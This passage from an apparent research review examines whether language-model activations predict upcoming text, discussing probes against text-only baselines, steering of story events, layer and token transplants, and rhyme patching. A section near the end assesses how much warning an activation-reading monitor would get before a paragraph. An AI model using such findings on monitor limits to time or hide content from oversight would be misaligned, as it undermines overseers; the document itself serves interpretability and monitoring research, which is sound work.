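where $I(A;Y)$, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. The gap can be large. Regeneration from the preceding text scored 0.82 and the trained map 0.55, so the text determined much more about the paragraph than the map got out of the activations at one token.

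The same limit applies to a text embedding, which is also a function of $X$. The inequality does not determine whether the activations or the embedding contain more information about the next paragraph. Comparing them shows how much information a particular kind of predictor, usually a linear one, can extract from each.

Information can be present in the text and still be hard to read from the activations. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of models that reason step by step before they answer. In one task, the prompt contains a string of digits and asks whether a certain digit occurs an even or an odd number of times. The prompt determines the answer, but the probe's probability for the right answer stayed at about 0.5, which is chance, until the model had counted the last digit. It then rose to 0.97.

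The next paragraph's topic can also be easier to read from the activations than from an embedding of the text, even when the text determines it. Suppose a prompt asks for a paragraph about bread and then one about lighthouses or monster trucks, whichever comes first alphabetically. An embedding of the prompt would probably reflect both candidates. If the model has already compared the two words when it reaches the break, a linear probe on its activations might find only lighthouses.

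### What a fair comparison needs

A weak text-only predictor would make the activations look better than they are. Several choices matter:

- Both predictors should use the same text, cut at the same character. If the prompts differ between responses, the text-only predictor needs the prompt too.
- Both should use the same training and test responses, the same type of probe and the same amount of tuning.
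- The vectors should be of similar size. The paragraph map reads 73,728 numbers per break, while a SONAR vector has 1,024, so a map from SONAR vectors would have far fewer weights with which to fit the data.
- The embedding model should be a strong one, and the researcher should try more than one view of the text. Embedding models tend to favour the opening of a passage, but the last few sentences often say more about what comes next, so an embedding of the recent context alone is worth including.
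- If the researcher chooses the best of many layers for the activations, that choice must not use the test data.

A further test is to train a third predictor on both the embedding and the activations. Someone monitoring a model can normally read the text too, so they need to know how much the activations improve on predictions from the text alone. The activations might improve the combined prediction even if they predict less accurately than the embedding by themselves.

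### Predicting the next event in a story

The best worked example of such a comparison is *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, which concerns events in stories rather than paragraphs. The researchers prompted four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters (OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) with "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. They sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and kept only stories of 500 to 4,000 tokens that the model had ended itself.

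GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then marked 23,355 main events, about 12 per story. The researchers define a main event as a passage that establishes a meaningful new state in the story. The model also labelled each event by where the change takes place: inside a character (a decision or a realisation), between characters (an alliance or a quarrel) or in the outside world (a change of place or possession). About 36% of the events have more than one label. Because the labels don't depend on the details of the plot, the same probe works on stories with very different plots.

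Three people checked the events in 30 of OLMo's stories without knowing which passages the model had marked. A majority accepted 92% of the events it had marked, compared with 29% of borderline passages and 5% of plainly uneventful ones. The judges often disagreed with each other about the labels, so part of the error in any prediction comes from the labels.

The probes read the activation at the end of one event and predict the labels of the next event, the one after it, and so on. For each model, the researchers trained logistic regressions on 300 stories, used 100 to choose one layer and the strength of the regularisation, and tested on the remaining 100. The text-only predictors used the same stories, the same type of regression and the text up to the same character. Their input did not include the prompt, which makes no difference because every story had the same one.

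The text vectors came from gemini-embedding-2 at its maximum size of 3,072 numbers. The researchers chose two main baselines, an embedding of the whole story so far and the average embedding of its chunks, which they split at the ends of events. They also tried an embedding of the last three sentences, TF–IDF (a word-frequency method), and a predictor that uses only the length of the story so far.

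They scored the predictors by average precision, which rewards a predictor for ranking the events that have a label above those that do not. If $P_k$ is the share of the top $k$ predictions that are correct and $R_k$ the share of all true cases among them, then

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k .$$

A perfect ranking has an average precision of 1, and a predictor that gives every event the same score has an average precision equal to the label's frequency. The table shows macro average precision, the average over the three labels, for the next event.

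| Predictor | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.701 | 0.643 | 0.754 | 0.656 |
| Embedding, whole story so far | 0.572 | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.575 |
| Embedding, average of chunks | 0.611 | 0.602 | 0.660 | 0.567 |
| Embedding, last three sentences | 0.622 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.590 |
| Word frequencies (TF–IDF) | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.608 | 0.528 |
| Length so far | 0.541 | 0.520 | 0.590 | 0.513 |
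| Label frequency | 0.472 | 0.430 | 0.473 | 0.466 |

The activations beat the better of the two main text predictors by 0.041 for Qwen, 0.081 for Gemma and Mistral, and 0.090 for OLMo. All four leads are statistically significant. The embedding of the last three sentences was the strongest text predictor for every model except Gemma, but the researchers left it out of their main significance tests. The activations beat the strongest text predictor for each model by 0.034 to 0.081.

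Most of what the probes recovered was also available from the text. The best text predictor gave 65% to 84% of the improvement over label frequency that the activations gave. Even the length of the story so far helped, especially for Gemma, where it gave about 40% of that improvement. This would make sense if Gemma's stories tend to have similar kinds of event at similar points.

The probes predicted significantly better than label frequency for at least the next four events in all four models, and for the next nine in Gemma. But beyond the next event, they never significantly beat both of the main text predictors. In Gemma, they did worse than the better text predictor from the third to the eleventh event ahead, by 0.043 at the sixth. Comparing the probes only with label frequency would therefore suggest that the activations contain information about the next four to nine events, whereas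 the comparison with the text predictors shows an advantage only for the next event.

OLMo may be a partial exception. Its activations led by about 0.027 on each of the second, third and fourth events ahead, and the confidence intervals only just include zero, so a larger test set might confirm a small advantage. Later events give less evidence because few stories are long enough to contain them, and only 12 test stories remained for OLMo's eleventh event ahead.

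The researchers also divided the results by position in the story, which required 1,300 significance tests. With their correction for multiple tests, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/1,300, or about 0.00004, for any result to be significant. They estimated each p-value from 10,000 random resamples, which can't give a value below about 0.0001. As they point out, no result in this analysis could have been significant, however large the advantage.

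The probe's lead in predicting the next event may partly come from information the model has already computed about the next few words. Neighbouring events are 344 characters apart on average, about the length of a paragraph in the Llama data, but some may begin almost at once. Splitting the results by distance to the next event would show how much these nearby events contribute to the lead.

Embedding models are also at a disadvantage because they are trained to give similar texts similar vectors, whereas language models are trained to predict what comes next. A stronger comparison would use a second language model of similar size that reads the same story. If probes on its activations did as well as probes on the activations of the model that wrote the story, the advantage over embedding models would come from general skill at predicting text. If they did worse, the activations of the model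 that wrote the story would contain information about its own writing habits. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tried stronger text predictors and do not claim the text lacks the information.

### Steering the stories

The same researchers tested whether changing the activations along a direction found by a probe changes the stories. They took the probe that predicts change between characters in the next event and converted its weights into a direction $v$ of length 1. While the model wrote a new story, they added a multiple of $v$ to the activation $x$ at one layer, at the last token of the prompt and at every token after it:

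$$x \leftarrow x + k\,\sigma v .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along $v$, measured at the end of the first event in the training stories, and $k$ is a strength from 1 to 32. A negative sign reverses the direction of the push. As a control, they added a random direction of the same size. The table gives the average share of OLMo's events that involved a change between characters, over 100 stories per condition.

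| Strength $k$ | No steering | Towards such events | Away from them | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39.5% | 56.6% | 15.1% | 32.9% |
| 32 | 41.0% | 67.1% | 8.3% | 33.2% |

At these strengths, the direction shifted OLMo's stories both ways, and by much more than the random direction did. But the effect was not specific. At $k = 16$, steering towards events between characters also lowered the share of events inside a character by 7 percentage points and the share of events in the outside world by 10. At $k = 32$, seven of the 100 stories steered the same way contained no main event, and eight had disruptive repetition.

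Gemma did not respond to steering in the same way, although its probes were the most accurate overall. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, no steering strength shifted its stories in both intended directions. At $k = 8$, both directions reduced the share of events between characters, and GPT-6 Sol flagged 22 of 30 stories steered one way and 29 of 30 steered the other as degenerate. At higher strengths, every steered story broke down. The researchers suggest that the layer they chose or how they applied the steering may be responsible, but two models are too few to tell.

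The OLMo result shows that the direction can influence what kind of story the model writes. It does not show that the activation at the end of an event determines the next event, because the researchers changed the activations at every token of the story. The direction might instead represent how much the story so far is about relationships. Strengthening it could then produce more events about relationships, even if the unmodified model never used it to prepare a particular event.

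### Earlier experiments by Pochinkov's group

Before the 2025 work on paragraphs, Pochinkov's group had tried to predict upcoming text from activations. They took 100-token passages from the Pile, had Mistral 7B write 20 more tokens, and trained several kinds of model to predict the activations of the new text from those of the old. The predictions were poor and varied little from one passage to another. The group then tried again with a sentence-embedding model instead of activations. The vectors predicted by a single-layer network only faintly matched the true ones. A deeper network reached a lower loss, but its predictions were nearly the same for every passage.

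The averaging that makes the paragraph map's output vague may also explain these near-constant predictions. The experiments are weak evidence about what the text contains, because the target was only 20 tokens long and the group judged the results mainly from heatmaps. But they show that neither activations nor embeddings are certain to work, and that a text-only predictor can fail because of its training. Researchers who report outperforming a text-only predictor should therefore also show that the predictor beats a constant guess.

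Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, including Pochinkov, trained simple classifiers to recognise the type of a text from Mistral 7B's activations, averaged over each piece of text (*Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, 2025). On texts that Mistral had written, the best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, for five types, including narrative, speech and code. On a collection of web pages with eight categories, it reached 0.71. The classifiers label text that the model is processing, so the results don't show whether its activations also predict later text.

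As a control relevant to text-only predictors, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated their procedure with a copy of Mistral whose weights were random. They report that probes on the trained model consistently did better and take this as evidence that the model represents text types. But they later called the gap between the two models surprisingly small and concluded that the probes seemed to rely more on spurious correlations than on meaningful features.

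A model with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it reads. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) studied two multilingual models and found that probes on randomly initialised versions did clearly better than always guessing the most common answer, though far worse than probes on the trained models. Earlier work it cites found that random models rely on word identity. Word identity helps a lot in telling code from speech, because code contains brackets and speech tends to contain "you" and "we". The random model is in effect a crude text-only predictor. Beating it shows that training has added something, but a good embedding model is much harder to beat.

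### Controls in studies of responses and reasoning

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on the activations at the end of a prompt to predict properties of the whole response, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps and the animal in a story. They compared the predictions with a random baseline, tested the networks on other datasets and, for length, compared the predictions with the language models' own estimates. These comparisons do not include a predictor that uses an embedding of the prompt, although the prompt's text may reveal such properties, as when a request for a one-sentence summary implies a short answer.

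Dong and colleagues argue that the probes' scores depend on learned computation, because the scores build up through the layers and do not come from the initial token embeddings alone. But the initial embedding at the last token of the prompt contains only that token. A poor score there shows that attention has not yet brought in the rest of the prompt, and is only weak evidence of how well a predictor that reads the whole prompt would do.

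Xu and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing and with the same model answering directly, without reasoning. On almost all tasks, direct answers were more accurate than the best probe on the first few tokens of the reasoning. The probes therefore recover less from these early tokens than the model can get from the question in one step. This is not a comparison with a text-only predictor, because direct answering also uses the model's activations.

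Their results on length show how a probe's success can mislead researchers when the text alone would allow the same prediction. In two of three structured tasks, probes at the start of the reasoning predicted its total length well. In both, the model must work through a list, so the reasoning grows with the list and its length can be estimated from the list. In the third task, the model must follow a path between two points in a network. The length depends on the path rather than on the size of the input, and the probes did poorly. The 2025 paragraph data contain a similar shortcut, because every prompt asks for an approximate length.

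### A text-only control for paragraph breaks

Neither of the two paragraph studies includes a text-only predictor in its comparisons, but one would be easy to add using the 2025 data. A researcher could embed the prompt and the response up to each break, fit the same kind of linear map from that embedding to the SONAR vector of the next paragraph on the same 100,000 breaks, and decode and score the result the same way. As a stronger control, another language model could write the next paragraph from the same text.

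Text-only predictors would probably predict the subject better than the trained map does, because the title usually names it. For example, the map produced a conclusion about pluralism for an essay on meritocracy, a mistake that someone who had read the essay would be unlikely to make.

The activations are more likely to beat a text-only predictor on things that depend on Llama's habits. After five paragraphs of an essay, a reader who sees only the text may not be able to tell whether Llama will add another argument, start a list or write a conclusion. That choice could be easy to read from Llama's activations at the break, and the transplants that kept a paragraph's role but lost its subject suggest that it sometimes is. Scoring role and subject separately would show whether the activations predict role better, even if they score lower on overall similarity.

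## Which layers and tokens carry the next paragraph's topic

Pochinkov and colleagues also asked which layers' activations carry the next topic at the break, and whether the tokens around the break carry it too. If the topic first appears at the break, a monitor that reads activations can't warn about the next paragraph before then.

### Swapping layers between two runs

The layer test uses the two house-cleaning prompts, which differ only in whether the second 50 words are about polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. The steps are:

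1. Run the model on both prompts and save the residual stream at the break for every layer.
2. Choose a cut layer $K$. Combine the streams of the kidney run up to layer $K$ with those of the truck run above it.
3. Transplant the combination into a blank context and let the model write many continuations.
4. Embed the continuations with all-mpnet-base-v2 and compare them with a reference paragraph on each topic.
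5. Repeat this for every $K$, and again with the two runs exchanged.

If $x_A$ is the stream from the kidney run and $x_B$ the stream from the truck run, the blank context receives

$$\hat{x}_2^{(l)} \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_A^{(l)} & l \le K \\ x_B^{(l)} & l > K. \end{cases}$$

With a low cut, nearly all the streams come from the truck run, so the continuations should be about trucks. As the cut rises, the continuations should change to kidney disease, and the layers where they change are the ones that matter for the topic.

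Moving the cut through the first 25 of the 42 layers changed the similarity by less than 0.05. Between layers 25 and 35 the changes were 0.15 to 0.25, with a separate jump of about 0.1 at the last layer. The researchers conclude that the layers 60% to 80% of the way through the model hold most of the information relevant to planning. They attribute the last jump to the next-token leak. If a combination takes only the final stream from the truck run, it may open with "Monster", but the later tokens can attend only to activations from the kidney run.

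The test locates the layers at which later tokens read the topic from the break, but the topic may already be present at the break in earlier layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information that arrives at layer 20 is usually still there at layer 30. Swapping the early layers might have little effect because attention has not yet copied the topic from the instruction to the break, or because later tokens don't read it in those layers. A probe trained at each layer to tell the two topics apart would help distinguish these explanations.

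The result also rests on a single pair of very different topics, kidneys and trucks. More similar topics, such as lighthouses and lightships, might separate at other layers.

The scoring also inflates the results, because the researchers kept only the continuation that best matched each reference. They did this to measure what information is available without penalising the transplant for its unreliability. The paper gives the number of continuations per cut as 100 in one place and 64 in another. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of 64 lies about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100 about 2.5, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

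Keeping only the best match can also hide a change of topic. Suppose a combination produces nine paragraphs on kidney disease for every one on trucks. A set of 64 will almost certainly include a truck paragraph, so the best match will be high for both topics, just as it would be if the model wrote about each half the time. Counting the paragraphs on each topic would show the difference.

This test used Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, rather than the paper's main model, Llama 3.2 3B. Sixty to eighty per cent of the way through Llama would be roughly layers 17 to 22, but the paper does not test whether the same range applies there.

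In Gemma, layers 25 to 35 overlap with the late layers where the 2024 attention study found that the boundary between the paragraphs fades. If later tokens still read the topic in these layers, the fading does not mean the topic has disappeared.

### The weights of the trained map

The trained map offers a view of the layers in Llama 3.2 3B. Its inputs come in 24 blocks, the attention and MLP outputs of the last 12 layers, and each block $s$ has its own part $W_s$ of the weight matrix. The researchers measured the size of each part by its Frobenius norm,

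$$\lVert W_s\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} W_{s,ij}^2}.$$

The attention blocks had a mean norm of 3.56 (± 0.42) and the MLP blocks 3.39 (± 0.38). If a larger norm means that the map relies more on a block, attention outputs contribute slightly more to the prediction. That would make sense if attention fetches the next topic from the instruction.

The difference of 0.17 is too small to support this. If the ± figures are standard deviations over 12 layers, its standard error is about 0.16. An earlier account of the work gives the two values being compared as results for layer 16 alone, so they may not be averages.

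Weight norms are weak evidence of which layers and tokens carry the topic. If two inputs always have the same value, the map can put a weight of 1 on either or 0.5 on both and make the same predictions with different norms. The outputs of neighbouring layers probably overlap in this way.

Part of each norm may also be left over from the random weights the map started with. By default, PyTorch, a standard software library for training such maps, gives every weight of a map with 73,728 inputs a variance of $1/(3 \times 73{,}728)$. A block with 3,072 inputs and 1,024 outputs would then have a norm of

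$$\sqrt{\frac{3{,}072 \times 1{,}024}{3 \times 73{,}728}} \approx 3.77$$

before any training. The published norms are slightly below this value. The paper does not state how the researchers initialised the map, and training must have changed the norms somewhat, because random blocks of this size would all have nearly the same norm. Still, a norm of 3.56 is about what an untrained block would have.

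A more direct test would train a separate map on each layer and compare the maps' errors on new paragraphs. The researchers' closest comparison found that the last 12 layers predicted about as well as all 28.

### Before, at and after the break

The researchers also used Gemma 2 9B to test individual tokens. They took 20 pairs of topics and transplanted the activations from each token within ten positions of the break. The model wrote 64 continuations for each position, and the researchers compared these with the original first and second paragraphs.

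In the main example, the first paragraph is about blockchain and the second is about ancient Mayan architecture. Continuations from tokens before the break had a similarity of 0.45–0.55 to the blockchain paragraph and 0.05–0.15 to the architecture paragraph. At the break, the similarity was 0.20–0.30 to the blockchain paragraph and 0.50–0.60 to the architecture paragraph. After the break, it was 0.10–0.20 and 0.70–0.80.

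Averaged over the 20 pairs, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 (± 0.08) before the break, 0.48 (± 0.15) at the break and 0.65 (± 0.12) after it. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the pairs, the standard errors are 0.02 to 0.03, so the jump at the break is much larger than chance would produce. The researchers call this moderate evidence that Gemma 2 9B is relatively myopic and mostly forms its plan for a paragraph when it processes the double newline.

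We would expect the further rise after the break even without planning. The third word of the lighthouse paragraph follows "Lighthouses warn", so the model has already read the topic by that point. A fair test would compare each position after the break with a cheat-K text that reveals the same number of tokens. Any advantage over that baseline would be information about text still to come. The paper does not make this comparison.

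The low similarity before the break is not conclusive evidence that the activations there lack the next topic, because a transplant shows only what the model would write next from that point. A continuation from the word "dough" has to finish the sentence about bread first. Even if the activations at "dough" contained the lighthouse topic, the text might reach it late or not at all, and embedding models give extra weight to openings. Dong and colleagues found that the end of a prompt can carry information about a whole response, so a topic might be readable well before its paragraph. A map trained on tokens before the break would test this better, but neither paragraph study trained one.

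The 0.48 at the break is also well below the 0.79 that transplants from the same model reached in 2024. Much of the drop may come from the later prompts, which told the model not to name the topic and so removed most of the next-token leak. The researchers may also have combined the 64 scores differently.

### Inserting a break

A topic that appears suddenly at the double newline might depend on that token or on the end of the first paragraph. To test which, the researchers replaced a token near the true break with a double newline, ran the model again and transplanted the activations from the inserted break. For example, the modified text might be "Bread rises because yeast makes" followed by a blank line.

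The table gives the similarity to the original second paragraph in both tests:

| Where the activations come from | Original text | Text with a double newline put there |
|---|---|---|
| Before the true break | 0.12 | 0.45 (five tokens early) |
| At the true break | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| After the true break | 0.65 | 0.31 (five tokens late) |

The token at the true break is already a double newline, so the replacement changes nothing there and the two tests should agree in the middle row. They give 0.48 and 0.62 instead, perhaps because they used different texts or combined the scores differently. Comparing the columns directly is therefore risky, but the difference in the first row is still large after a correction. Scaling 0.45 down by the ratio of the two middle values gives 0.35, which is about three times 0.12.

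These results suggest that the double newline prompts the model to look up the next topic. Within a sentence, the next word depends mostly on that sentence, but the first word after a blank line depends on which item in the instruction comes next. Attention can fetch that item at the break, so the model need not have stored a plan beforehand. If so, an early break would bring up the second topic even though the first paragraph is unfinished.

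The drop to 0.31 for a late break fits the same explanation. Five tokens into the lighthouse paragraph, the model has already started on the last topic in the instruction, so after another blank line it may add a closing remark or start something else.

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that inserting a double newline can make the model plan the next paragraph in some cases but not generally. The effect varied greatly from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.18, about the size of the gap between an early break and the true one.

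The test also lacks a control with some other token. Replacing a word with a double newline leaves a broken sentence, and the model might start afresh after any such disruption. Replacing the same word with a full stop or a single newline would show whether the paragraph break itself has an effect. The prompts matter too, because they list the topics in order, so the model can look up the next one. If an essay's instructions left the next topic open, the model would have to work it out from the text.

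### Context stored on punctuation

Other studies have found that punctuation tokens collect information about the text before them. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured this by training a copy of a language model to rebuild the preceding text from the activations at a single token, combined over all layers into a vector $e_i$. Their score for token $i$ is the loss of this reconstruction,

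$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i),$$

so a low score means that the token holds a lot of context. On fragments of Wikipedia, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Nouns had some of the highest.

They also deleted such tokens from test questions. On BABILong, which hides facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 42.0% to 37.7% without punctuation and to 33.4% without common function words. On the exam questions of MMLU, removing punctuation lowered the same model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Deleting a comma removes a place where the model might store context, but it also makes the text harder to read, so these drops don't show that the model needed the stored context.

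*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) tests a stricter kind of reconstruction. The researchers took the activation of the full stop after a sentence or a list, at five depths in each of seven models, and trained a small transformer to reproduce the preceding words exactly. It always reproduced simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", at every depth. It typically reproduced more than 85% of the lists of three to five nouns and more than half of the sentences with complex syntax. A full stop's activation can therefore hold a whole short sentence, including its word order. But the researchers point out that the newly trained transformer reads this information, so the experiment does not show that the language models use it.

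Models seem to differ in whether they use it. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. They then tested whether the model needs the activations of full stops and question marks by setting them to zero, one layer at a time, and whether those activations are enough by keeping only them and setting all the others to zero.

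The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 in DeepSeek, and none in Gemma. Part of the GPT-2 result may be trivial, because the question mark ends the prompt and the model has to produce its answer there. Swapping the activation of the first full stop between two prompts avoids this problem. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the swap carried over facts from the other prompt most often at layer 4, with a success rate of about 60% in DeepSeek. In Gemma, the swap had a negligible effect.

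These findings concern text the model has already read. A break can summarise the bread paragraph without containing anything about lighthouses, although the model has to register that the first topic is finished before it can move to the second. Evidence that newlines also hold information about later words is mixed. *Planning or Improvisation?* counted active features (activation patterns extracted by a separate tool) in open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and found that features pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common at newlines than in the middle of lines. Ma and Rui, however, showed that the rhyme can be decoded at the newline in larger models.

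### How much warning a monitor would get

The evidence from Gemma 2 9B suggests that a monitor could detect the next paragraph's topic one token before the paragraph begins. At 50 tokens a second, that leaves only 20 milliseconds, but a system can pause the model at every double newline while the monitor works. A more serious limit is that the monitor can predict the topic of only one paragraph ahead, and only once the previous paragraph is complete.

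A simpler system could let the model finish the paragraph and check the exact words before showing them to anyone. The trained map, by contrast, often recovers the subject but few of the details. The transplant would not save time either, because the model has to write a paragraph to produce the decoded text.

The map takes less compute than Llama 3.2 3B because it has roughly a fortieth as many weights and uses them once per paragraph instead of once per token. A monitor for a few forbidden subjects could classify the predicted vector without decoding it into text. It might serve as a first filter to select paragraphs for a closer check.

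Studies of other kinds of text have also found that probes can predict only a few tokens ahead. Xu and colleagues trained probes on step-by-step reasoning to predict up to eight tokens ahead. The true token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time only for the next two tokens, and the probes predicted further ahead only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. On ordinary text from the Pile, Ma and Rui found that probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guesses from word frequency alone. Exact words are harder to predict than a topic, so these results don't rule out that activations carry the general subject further ahead.

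The story experiments in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* suggest a more useful measure of lead time, which is how far ahead the activations predict better than the preceding text does. By that measure the lead was one event, an average of about 60 words, or 4.6% of a story.

When the instruction names the topics, a monitor can read them there before the model writes anything. Activations would add the most warning when the model is about to depart from what the prompt suggests, but neither paragraph study includes such cases. Pochinkov and colleagues leave monitoring to future work. Repeating their position test on larger models would take few resources and could show whether the next topic is detectable earlier. If it is, similarity to the second paragraph would rise before the break.

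## Does the model use what can be decoded?

Transplanting the activation at a paragraph break into an empty context shows that it can steer the model when there is no other text in the context, but not that the model relies on it in the original text, where the instruction also supplies the topic. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave to future research how much the signals they decode causally affect what the model writes.

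### Swapping the break in a full context

A direct test needs two runs with the same bread paragraph. The instruction in run A asks for lighthouses next, and the one in run B asks for monster trucks. The researcher saves the activations at the break in run B, writes them over the break in run A, leaves the rest of run A in place and lets the model continue. At a later token $t$, attention then computes

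$$\tilde{x}_t^{(l)} = x_t^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:b-1}^{A,(l)},\; x_b^{B,(l)},\; x_{b+1:t}^{(l)}\big).$$

Suppose a model is about to write a paragraph about lighthouses, and we replace its activation at the paragraph break with one from a text whose next paragraph is about trucks. If the model then writes about trucks, the topic came from the activation at the break. If it still writes about lighthouses, the topic came from elsewhere, even if a probe can accurately decode "trucks" from the swapped activation.

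The next-token leak affects this test too, because copying the last layer would make run A open with "Monster". Giving both runs the same neutral opening words avoids this. A failed swap is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the instruction to write about lighthouses is still present and may outweigh information at the break that the model normally uses.

A successful swap shows that the model uses the activation at the break, but the model may not need it. To test this, the researcher could replace the break's activation in run A with an average over many breaks, which carries no particular topic. If the paragraph is still about lighthouses, the model does not need the information at the break.

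Neither paragraph study ran these tests. The layer swaps in Gemma 2 9B mixed activations from two runs, but in an empty context. The steering experiments on stories kept the full context but changed every token, so they can't isolate the effect of a single token.

### A swap on short stories

Hanna and Ameisen made a similar swap on ordinary prose to check a claim by Dong and colleagues, who had decoded the animal in a story from the activations at the end of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals, usually at least 600 stories, and trained small networks to predict the animal from the activations at the prompt's last token. For Llama 3 8B, the F1 score was 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first, close to the original finding. Qwen3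 8B and 32B scored near 0.6, and the other models scored below 0.5.

They then paired each prompt with one that had produced a different animal, and copied the last token's activations from the second prompt into the first at every layer. The output switched to the second prompt's animal in under 10% of cases for every model they tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The swap mostly failed even though copying every layer also transfers the probabilities for the first new token, an advantage it shares with a paragraph transplant.

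In one printed continuation, after a sentence about Mia and Dad polishing their car, the model wrote that "a small, curious fox" darted into the garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written everything before "fox" without having chosen the animal. A probe could still do well by learning which animals tend to appear in which settings.

The result may not carry over to paragraph topics. The swap affected Llama 3 8B, the only model in the test that was also in the earlier study, more than it affected the others. An animal is also a detail, and paragraph transplants preserve details less often than subjects.

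### Rhymes at a line break

Ma and Rui's study of rhyming couplets is the most thorough comparison of what can be decoded at a line break with what the model uses. At the line break, the model has not yet written the second line, but the last word of the first line determines the sound that should end it. Ma and Rui call an activation "planning-compatible" if a probe can predict the rhyme word from it substantially better than from activations at other positions. They call it a "causally active planning site" if replacing it with the activation from a run with a different rhyme shifts the output towards that rhyme.

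The researchers trained their probes on 1,000 couplets that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written and the models under study had completed. They compared probes at the newline with probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the newline probes' lead in accuracy grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the lead was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest. Their control on ordinary text, described earlier, shows that this kind of signal does not appear at every token.

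But the newline's activation could encode the rhyme even if no later token gets it from there. Tokens often attend strongly to recent ones, and if the newline does this with the last word, its activation will reflect that word's sound, and a probe can predict a rhyming word from that alone. Ma and Rui raise this explanation and test it by patching, which means overwriting an activation with one from another run.

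The experiment used five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "silent doom" and "silent dread", with 20 completions per pair. In the listed prompts, both versions also include the first three words of the second line ("when suddenly they"). The patch therefore can't work by changing the line's first word, as a paragraph transplant can. After a successful patch from "dread" into "doom", the line continued "heard a creaking bed".

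The table gives the share of completions that took the other run's rhyme when the researchers patched all layers at once, the version closest to the paragraph transplant:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B encode the rhyme at the newline but get it from the last word. Only Gemma 3 27B uses the newline. When the researchers patched Gemma's layers one at a time, the last word had a strong effect in early layers. That effect dropped sharply around layer 30, so the model must get the rhyme from somewhere else after that. Meanwhile, the newline's effect rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33 (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), ranging from 40% to 90% across the five pairs.

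Ma and Rui checked that the effect depends on the content of the patch. At the last word, patching in an all-zero vector or an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather almost never produced the other rhyme. They repeated the comparison with steering vectors, which need far more data, and found the same pattern in the three largest models.

They traced the newline's information in Gemma 3 27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ranked the heads by how much attention the newline pays to the last word through them. The top three gave it 95% to 99% of their attention, but patching one, two or three heads at the newline had almost no effect. Patching five redirected the rhyme in 46% of completions. A stricter version had two stages:

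1. In the original run, replace only the last word's activation with the one from the other run, and record what each head then adds at the newline.
2. Insert those recorded outputs at the newline of an otherwise unmodified run.

Patching the five heads with this method redirected the rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the 63% achieved by replacing the newline's whole stream at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads redirected it in 0% of completions, as did patching the MLP outputs at the newline. The five heads evidently copy the rhyme from the last word to the newline. With so few prompt pairs, the 90% is only a rough estimate.

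Llama 3 3B, which is the same size as the main model in the 2025 paragraph paper, makes no detectable use of the newline when writing rhymes. It may still use paragraph breaks. A rhyme depends on one word, which any later token can attend to directly. To find the next topic, the model has to compute which part of the instruction it has already completed, and later tokens might reuse that result from the break instead of recomputing it. Ma and Rui leave prose to future work, so this is a guess.

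### Preparing the words before the rhyme

The experiments on couplets also test whether a model chooses the earlier words of a line to suit its ending. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model made by Anthropic (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). They broke the model's activations into features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

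Features for "rabbit" were already active at the newline. They promoted other features that are active before comparison phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, Claude ended the line with "habit" much more often and led up to it differently, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One line about boxes of books then described pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

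The suppression experiment is especially informative because it removes something the model computed itself and leaves the full context in place, whereas a transplant only adds something from outside. But the evidence is a small number of examples from one closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat the work.

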